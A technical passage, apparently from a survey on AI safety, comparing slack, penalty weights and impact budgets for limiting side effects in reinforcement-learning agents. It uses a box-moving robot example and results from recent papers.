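These algorithms have the same convergence guarantees as the methods they build on, so they may reach only a local optimum. The theorem also requires τ to shrink towards zero, which gives a strict priority order. Holding τ at a fixed δ would turn the condition into slack over the whole run, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

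Skalse and colleagues mostly have in mind agents whose first objective is safety. They see it as an advantage that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe an agent can be. They promise safety only in the final policy, not during training.

### Projected gradients

Another way to protect the first objective is to check each update before making it. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves an objective fastest. If g₁ is the gradient for the task and g₂ the gradient for reducing side effects, the two may conflict. The agent can then remove the part of g₂ that would harm the task:

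$$d=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1\qquad\text{if } g_1\cdot g_2<0$$

With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), following g₂ would undo progress on the task, while the corrected direction (0, 1) reduces side effects without affecting that progress. Tercan and Prabhu proposed an algorithm that makes this kind of correction, with a setting for how cautious it should be.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, extended the idea to longer lists of objectives. Their agent follows the gradient of the lowest-priority objective as closely as it can without, to a first approximation, harming any higher one. On its own, the corrected direction above never improves the task, so an agent that has barely learned its task may stop making progress on it. Qiu and colleagues therefore draw a random number N before each update and consider only the top N objectives, so that some updates are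 based on the task alone.

They proved that the method converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum if the objectives are smooth and the steps small enough. In variants of a two-dimensional navigation problem, it performed better and more stably than the methods of Tercan and Prabhu and of Skalse and colleagues. The experiments cover prioritised navigation tasks, not side effects in general.

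By default, no update is allowed to reduce a higher-priority objective. The designer can allow a small loss, but this allowance applies to each update separately, so it doesn't limit the total loss over what may be thousands of updates. A loosely set local slack has the same weakness.

A related method now works for large language models. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a model with about 30 billion parameters to solve mathematical problems correctly, reason well and be concise, in that order. They first trained a separate expert model for each of several goals. The student model then writes an answer, and the expert for the highest-priority goal that the answer falls short on supplies a correction. The method removes any part of the correction that opposes the experts for higher-priority goals before the student learns from it.

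Jang and colleagues measured how much of each expert's improvement the student kept. With two experts, the student kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness, compared with about 57% for the best alternative tested. Routing answers to experts in order of priority also worked better than routing them at random.

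These are good results for a strict order, though Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. A longer answer is also a much milder problem than a deleted file, and the experiment doesn't test side effects.

### Training with an adjustable multiplier

For a budget, the most common approach is to train with a weighted penalty and let the weight change. The agent trains for a while on the reward r − λc. It then estimates its average side-effect cost and updates the weight:

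$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,[\,\hat J_{\text{side}}-B\,]\big)$$

The penalty weight on side effects, λ, rises when the agent exceeds its budget, B, and falls when the agent is under budget. The designer specifies B and doesn't have to guess the value of λ that makes the agent use its budget.

Suppose the designer trains the box-moving robot this way, with B at 3, ρ at 0.02 and λ starting at 0.5. The robot first takes Straight, which exceeds the budget by 3 units, so λ rises by 0.06 a round. Once λ passes 0.8, the robot switches to Detour, which leaves 2 units unused, and λ falls by 0.04 a round until the robot switches back. In the long run, the robot takes Straight in two rounds out of five, so its side-effect cost averages exactly 3. But when the designer stops training, the final plan is whichever one the robot was following, and that may be Straight, which exceeds the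 budget.

The multiplier also rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so it can't prevent violations during training. Even in the best case, it keeps the agent within budget only on average, not on every run.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested multiplier training on problems where the budget limits how often an agent intervenes. In one problem, the agent orders stock for a simulated warehouse. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, placed about 68 orders and met 98.6% of demand. With a multiplier added, it placed about 40 orders and met only 61.5%. The same hard limit applied to both agents, so the multiplier wasn't needed to enforce it and mostly made the agent too cautious. Results varied widely between the five training runs, and one was much better than the rest.

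### A hard limit against a soft penalty

Mguni and colleagues also compared a hard limit with a fixed penalty. Their agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes over 24 hours, with a budget of 40 interventions. Under the hard limit, the agent can see how much budget is left, and the software blocks any dose that would exceed it. Under the fixed penalty, each intervention reduces the reward, with a penalty weight of 0.1.

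| | Hard limit | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doses per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with glucose in the target range | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Return | −28.3 | −29.0 |

The agent with the soft penalty exceeded the budget of 40 doses by 106.5%. Mguni and colleagues conclude that a budget belongs in the agent's state and set of allowed actions, not in its reward.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the percentage makes it seem. Mguni and colleagues tested only one penalty weight, and a larger one would presumably have reduced the number of doses. They also hid the remaining budget from the agent with the penalty, so the two agents differed in what they could observe as well as in how their doses were limited. Each agent was trained only once, on the same virtual patient. The researchers acknowledge that the agent with the hard limit stayed within its budget because the software prevented it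 from going over.

Even the size of the overrun is uncertain. Another agent in the study averaged 43.4 doses without breaking the same limit, apparently because two kinds of insulin given at the same time counted as one intervention. If so, the overrun was between 32% and 106.5%.

The experiment limits the use of a treatment, not side effects. Blocking single actions is enough here because withholding a dose uses no budget, whereas a robot already halfway across a rug uses budget even if it stops.

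### Language-model agents with a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to stay within a budget that changes from one task to the next. Most of the tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to carry out requests in simulated apps. The budget limits the number of steps, the amount of text the model generates, or the number of calls to the apps. Because it limits only the resources an agent uses, an agent could stay well within its budget and still delete someone's files.

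The agent reads its total and remaining budget at every turn, but this information alone wasn't enough. With a budget of 36 steps, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters successfully finished only 37% of tasks within the budget, and one with 4 billion finished 19%.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, which differ mainly in what happens when a run goes over budget. The table shows five of them. For each budget, the researchers measured how far each objective's success rate within budget fell below the best method's.

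| Treatment of a run that exceeds its budget | Average gap to the best method (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stop the run at the limit | 7.56 |
| Let it finish, with a reward of 0 | 3.33 |
| Let it finish, with a reward of −1 | 6.00 |
| Subtract a learned price that depends on how often the agent overspends | 7.46 |
| Subtract a learned price and a penalty for the size of the overspend | 2.92 |

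Each budget has its own learned multiplier, which depends on how often the agent exceeds that budget rather than on its average use. This is closer to requiring the agent to stay within the budget with a stated probability than to capping its average use. With a single multiplier for all budgets, the agent could exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying well under the generous ones.

The fixed reward of −1, which makes any overspend worse than failing the task, was generally the most reliable way to stay within budget, though no method did so in every run. The most reliable method didn't necessarily have the best success rate. When a learned price is used alone, Lamb and colleagues cap it at 1, the reward for success, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. This is reasonable when the overspend is a few extra steps, but for serious side effects a designer would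 want the opposite ranking, which the fixed −1 provides.

Training taught the agents to plan around the limit, and they also did so with budgets they hadn't seen and on a different set of tasks. With 10 steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. This was intended, since the instructions encouraged them to combine calls, but it also shows that an agent can respond to a cap by doing more of what the cap doesn't count. An agent with a limit on how many files it may change could learn to make larger changes to each one.

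Letting runs continue past the limit during training gave better results than stopping them, even when the runs that went over earned nothing. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from the actions it takes after the limit. Those actions used only computing time because the app was simulated. An agent learning to limit side effects this way would have to cause too many of them first, so it should be trained in a simulator.

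## Setting the allowance and keeping account of it

The designer has to choose the size of the slack or impact budget. The right slack depends on how much task return the user is willing to lose, while the right budget depends on how much harm the user will tolerate and how much the task requires, because an agent with too small a budget can't do its job.

### Choosing the size

Miura and colleagues say that slack implicitly assumes that, for some problems, people can state an acceptable loss more easily than an absolute limit. This is plausible for travel time, because a passenger can accept ten extra minutes without knowing how long the trip takes, and the planner works out the fastest route. It is less plausible when the task return is a sum of abstract reward points, because few people could say whether losing 4 points out of 10 matters. An acceptable loss also depends on what it achieves.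 The passenger may accept a ten-minute delay to avoid splashing a crowd at a bus stop, but not to avoid splashing an empty pavement.

For some kinds of harm, people already know an absolute limit, such as the cleaning bill they are prepared to pay or the number of files a program may delete. A designer can also set a budget in relative terms. The rescue problem that Miura and colleagues used originally came with a fuel limit of half what the vehicle would burn if it only tried to be quick. For the box-moving robot, half of Straight's side-effect cost is 3, and with a budget of 3 the robot chooses Detour if it has to follow a single plan. The drawback of a relative budget is that it is larger when the unrestricted plan is more harmful.

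A budget that suits one task rarely suits another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes an experiment with the same budget of 20 for six simulated robot tasks. The robots still earned high returns on tasks such as running, but returns fell to near zero on pushing an object and pressing buttons with all four learning methods. Researchers therefore usually set a separate budget for each task.

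A designer can choose a budget using the slack rule's calculation, which minimises side effects subject to the lowest acceptable task return. If the box-moving robot has to earn at least 6 points, the minimum is 1 unit of side effects, so it could not earn them on a budget below 1. The owner then only has to decide whether 1 unit is tolerable.

If nobody knows the right size, the designer can start cautiously and adjust, which for a budget means starting near zero and raising it. *Towards a New Impact Measure* recommends this for N, the number of small reference impacts that the agent may have. It advises stopping as soon as the agent is useful, because nobody knows in advance which plans the next increase will allow. The researcher Abram Demski objected that the scheme invites human greed. Turner agreed, but saw no way to automatically find the lowest level that is both workable and safe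 without building in human values. The owner of the box-moving robot would also be tempted to raise the budget, since raising it from 1 to 6 increases the task return from 6 points to 10.

With slack, by contrast, zero is the least cautious setting for side effects, because it makes the robot drive straight across the rug. A designer who wants to start from a safe setting has to begin with a slack of 10 or more, at which the robot waits, and lower it until the robot does something useful.

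Sometimes the agent has to estimate the limit from data. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) finds that stricter estimates lead to fewer violations but more lost reward. If the owner's tolerance for dirt is between 1 and 5 units, the robot takes Detour if it assumes 1 and Edge if it assumes 5. A designer can also pick a point in between, but must then choose another number to trade safety against performance.

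### Using up the whole allowance

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which an agent gives up a lot of task return for little benefit. It needs a slack of 50% of the best task return to avoid side effects completely, but with a slack of 25% its expected penalty would be 3. Giving up the extra 25% therefore prevents less harm than one mild side effect, which scored 5 in their experiments. They acknowledge that many users would not want this trade, and that their method of estimating slack does nothing to avoid it.

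A budget has the same problem in reverse. A robot with a budget of 4 would take Edge and add 3 units of dirt, even if Edge returned only a hundredth of a point more than Detour.

One remedy comes from operations research, where it is called the augmented ε-constraint method. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for problems with several objectives, gives the general formula. For an impact budget, it becomes

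$$\max_\pi\;J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-\rho\,J_{\text{side}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{side}}(\pi)\le B$$

where ρ is a small positive weight. Its usual purpose is to break ties, so that the agent never causes harm for no gain at all. *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem* (2024), which is about choosing features for the next version of a program, reports that values between 0.000001 and 0.001 generally work well. A larger weight may cause the method to miss some efficient plans, and a smaller one can disappear in rounding errors.

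A weight that only breaks ties doesn't stop the robot from making bad trades. At ρ = 0.001, the 3 extra units of dirt count for 0.003 points, so the robot still accepts them for a gain of 0.01. ρ has to be above 0.0033 to prevent this, and above 1/3 to keep the robot off the original Edge, which returns 7. At that size, ρ is a penalty weight, and the designer again has to decide how many points a unit of dirt is worth.

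The same remedy applies to slack: give the agent a small reward for task return inside the limit. If the best return in the example from Saisubramanian and colleagues is 100 points, the agent would refuse the extra 25-point loss only if it valued each point at more than 0.12 units of harm.

The designer could instead run the planner at several settings and let the user pick from the results. The user would not have to name a rate but would still have to make the trade. For example, an owner who picks Detour over Straight gives up 4 points to avoid 5 units of dirt. Miura and colleagues add that a long list of plans may be hard to present.

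Another option is to give the agent a target, as SatisfIA does. A robot with a target of 6 points has no reason to take Edge for a little more, but the designer still has to choose the target.

Combining a limit with a weight is still better than using a weight alone, because a badly chosen weight does less damage. Whatever the weight, the robot can't cause more than 4 units of measured side effects with a budget of 4, or lose more than 4 points with a slack of 4. The designer needs only a roughly correct weight for choosing among the options within the limit.

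### Slack that starts afresh

Many agents replan during a task, for example when they find a door closed. If such an agent gets its full slack back each time it replans, it can lose far more than the designer intended.

Suppose that nothing happens by chance and later rewards count in full. Let V₁ be the best total return when the agent first plans. Its plan may return as little as V₁ − δ. When it plans again partway through, it could still finish the first plan, so the best total is now at least V₁ − δ. The second plan may fall short of that by another δ. After k plans, the total can be as low as V₁ − kδ.

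A robot that gets a new slack each time it replans can lose the full slack every time. Suppose there are five rugs in its path. Driving over them adds 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of dirt, in that order, and going around any one of them loses a point. If the robot plans once with a slack of 1, it goes around the first rug and drives over the rest. If it replans at every rug with a new slack of 1, it goes around all five. This adds no dirt but loses 5 points, when the owner agreed to lose only 1.

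Discounting can make this much worse, because dirt made later counts for less. Suppose the box-moving robot has a slack of 5, a discount factor of 0.95 and the option of waiting for a step. Its best single plan is to wait three steps and then take Detour, which gives a task return of about 5.1, just above the minimum of 5, and lowers the side-effect cost from 1 to about 0.86. But if it replans after every step with the full slack, it faces the same problem each time, decides again to wait three steps, and never moves the box.

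The designer can prevent this by having the agent keep a running account of its slack. At each step, the agent subtracts the loss from its chosen action, V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the best task return from its current state and Q(s, a) is the best return if it takes action a. With discounting, it then divides the remainder by γ. The robot at the rugs has no slack left after the first rug, and the waiting robot takes Detour after three steps, as planned.

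Only losses that the robot chooses use up its slack. If someone puts a sofa in its way, the best return falls but its slack stays the same. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) recommend that limits in general apply only to what the decision-maker can control.

### Budgets and new information

An agent with an impact budget can also go wrong when it replans, even if it has caused no harm so far. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can take either of two tunnels through a cave. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes 10 units of damage to the wheels. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5. Before it chooses, it gets a sensor reading that is correct 80% of the time.

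Under a cap on average damage, the best plan is to take tunnel A whatever the sensor shows. The expected damage is 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one, which averages to the limit of 5. So in half of its runs, the rover enters a tunnel where it expects to exceed the limit, although a safe tunnel is available. If it planned again after a rocky reading, with the same limit, it would switch to tunnel B. In a simplified version of the problem, the original plan earns 12, a plan that chooses tunnel B from the start earns 10, and setting out for tunnel A and then planning again earns less than either.

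The two stages can be made to agree by changing the limit along with the information. The original plan remains the best one if the limit becomes 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one. Chong and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for long-run averages. They also show why a designer may not want this, using the example of a person who limits the average chance of going broke before retirement. Winning the lottery is so unlikely that going broke afterwards hardly affects the average, so the best policy after a win is to squander the money. An agent with a budget for its average impact may be similarly reckless in rare situations.

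Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit after every possible reading. The agent keeps track of its remaining budget, as under a per-run cap, but subtracts each action's expected cost rather than its actual cost. The rover then can't enter tunnel A after a rocky reading. It may still exceed the limit in a particular run, because a tunnel that seems clear may turn out to be rocky. Ho and colleagues also proved that if any policy meets these limits, at least one of the best policies never chooses at random.

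### Budgets that refill

A budget also needs a time period. Turner's 2018 design adds up an agent's past impacts over a long period called an epoch, then resets the total to zero. An agent that runs for ten epochs can therefore use its budget ten times.

Turner lists several further problems caused by the end of an epoch. As the end approaches, the measure captures less and less of an action's long-term impact, so the agent may gain by waiting. It could also set up a mechanism that delays the harm until the next epoch. Turner doubts that an endless epoch would work, since it would probably reduce the reference impact to zero, and the agent would then do nothing. Letting the epoch move forward with the agent seems to make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. Turner suggests that people could commit to shutting down any agent that stays idle for a long time and then resumes, but asks how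 far this can be trusted.

A budget that refills has already caused problems in data protection. Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that they reveal little about any one person, and a privacy budget limits how much they may reveal. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) explains that the losses from separate submissions add up, so the number of submissions over a device's lifetime matters as well as the loss from each. According to *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), Apple's first system allowed each person a budget of 16 per day, and within a few days the total was too high to guarantee meaningful privacy. The paper argues that what a budget covers and how long it lasts matter more than its exact value.

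Refilling a side-effect budget makes sense if the harm goes away. A daily budget for dirt is reasonable if someone cleans the rug every evening, but a daily budget of one broken vase would eventually let a robot break every vase in the house. Even with dirt, the robot could use one day's budget just before midnight and the next day's just after, leaving twice the intended amount on the rug. Applying the limit to every 24-hour period, rather than each calendar day, would prevent this.

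### Tasks, copies and helpers

Dividing the work can have the same effect as refilling the budget. If a user splits one job into six tasks and gives each a budget of 1, the total harm can reach 6, as much as driving the box straight across the rug would cause. A hundred copies of an agent, each with a budget of 1, can cause 100 units of harm even if every copy stays within its limit. If each copy also has a slack of 4, together they can lose 400 points.

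A smaller budget for each copy solves this only if the total harm is the sum of the harms each copy would do alone. The warehouse robots that block a corridor together, for example, might each be within budget when checked separately.

In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot barely worsens the blockage in a corridor that ten are already blocking. With the formula's constants set to 1, ten robots cause 2.4 units of harm and the eleventh adds less than 0.1. A system that penalizes each robot only for the harm it adds would barely penalize the eleventh, although it blocks the corridor as much as the others do. Someone therefore has to measure the joint harm and keep one account for the whole group.

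An agent may also start helper programs to do part of its work. Turner argues that attainable utility preservation covers this case, because creating a powerful successor counts as roughly the same impact as being one. This depends on whether the successor changes the first agent's own ability to reach various goals, which is what the measure tracks. A helper that does the work without changing that ability might add little to the score. A simpler measure, such as the number of files the agent itself changes, would not count anything the helper does. It is safer for the agent to give each helper part of its own remaining budget, and for the measure to count harm caused by any of the programs.

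### Errors in the side-effect score

Even perfect accounting covers only the harm that the measure scores. The table shows how the box-moving robot responds to errors in a single plan's score, assuming it must follow one plan and breaks ties in favor of the higher task return.

| Error | λ = 1 | δ = 4 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Straight scores 3 instead of 6 | **Straight** | Detour | Detour |
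| Straight scores 0 instead of 6 | **Straight** | **Straight** | **Straight** |
| Detour scores 3 instead of 1 | **Straight** | Detour | **Wait** |
| Detour scores 7 instead of 1 | **Straight** | **Edge** | **Wait** |

If the measure misses enough of the harm, every rule allows that harm. If the measure exaggerates the harm from Detour, the robot with a budget stops working, while the robot with a penalty weight switches to the plan that does the most damage. The robot with slack stays with Detour until another acceptable plan scores lower on the measure.

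If no plan's score is wrong by more than e, an agent with a budget of B causes at most B + e units of real harm, so a designer can allow for the error by reducing B. If the owner can tolerate 4 units and the measure may understate harm by up to 2, a budget of 2 is safe. But the agent's task return is only guaranteed to reach what a budget of B − e would allow under an exact measure, which may be far less. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies limits that must hold throughout every run, warns that even a slight change in the costs or the budget can drastically reduce what an agent achieves. If the measure scores Detour at 1.01, a robot with a budget of 1 waits, and its return falls from 6 to zero.

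With slack, the agent never loses more than δ on the task, however wrong the side-effect score is. If that score is off by at most e, the agent's real side effects are at most 2e above the lowest that any acceptable plan could achieve, because the score may be e too low for the chosen plan and e too high for the best one. With a weighted penalty, the same errors can put the agent's true combined score up to 2λe below the best, but this bound doesn't limit the loss on either objective separately.

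Some measures overstate the impact of almost everything an agent does. Lindner and colleagues discuss environments so sensitive that even ordinary movement changes a great deal, for example by altering the weather. They expect an agent there to do nothing unless the penalty weight is small, but a small weight may not prevent real harm.

Suppose that, in the box-moving robot example, the measure adds 100 units to every plan except Wait. Detour now beats Wait only if λ is below about 0.06, but it still beats Straight only if λ is above 0.8. No weight makes the robot choose Detour any more, so it either waits or drives straight across the rug. A slack of 4 still leads to Detour, because the extra 100 units don't change the ranking of the three routes. A budget can work too, but it has to be at least 101 and below 104, so the designer has to know the irrelevant part of the score almost exactly.

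These limits on the damage from errors don't help with a side effect nobody has thought of, because nobody can say how large e is. Suppose Detour also scratches a wooden floor, causing 8 units of damage that the measure leaves out. With a budget of 6, the robot takes Straight and causes 6 units of real harm. If a worried owner cuts the budget to 1, the robot switches to Detour, which earns 4 points less and causes 9 units of harm. Raising the slack from zero to 4, or the weight from 0.5 to 1, has the same result.
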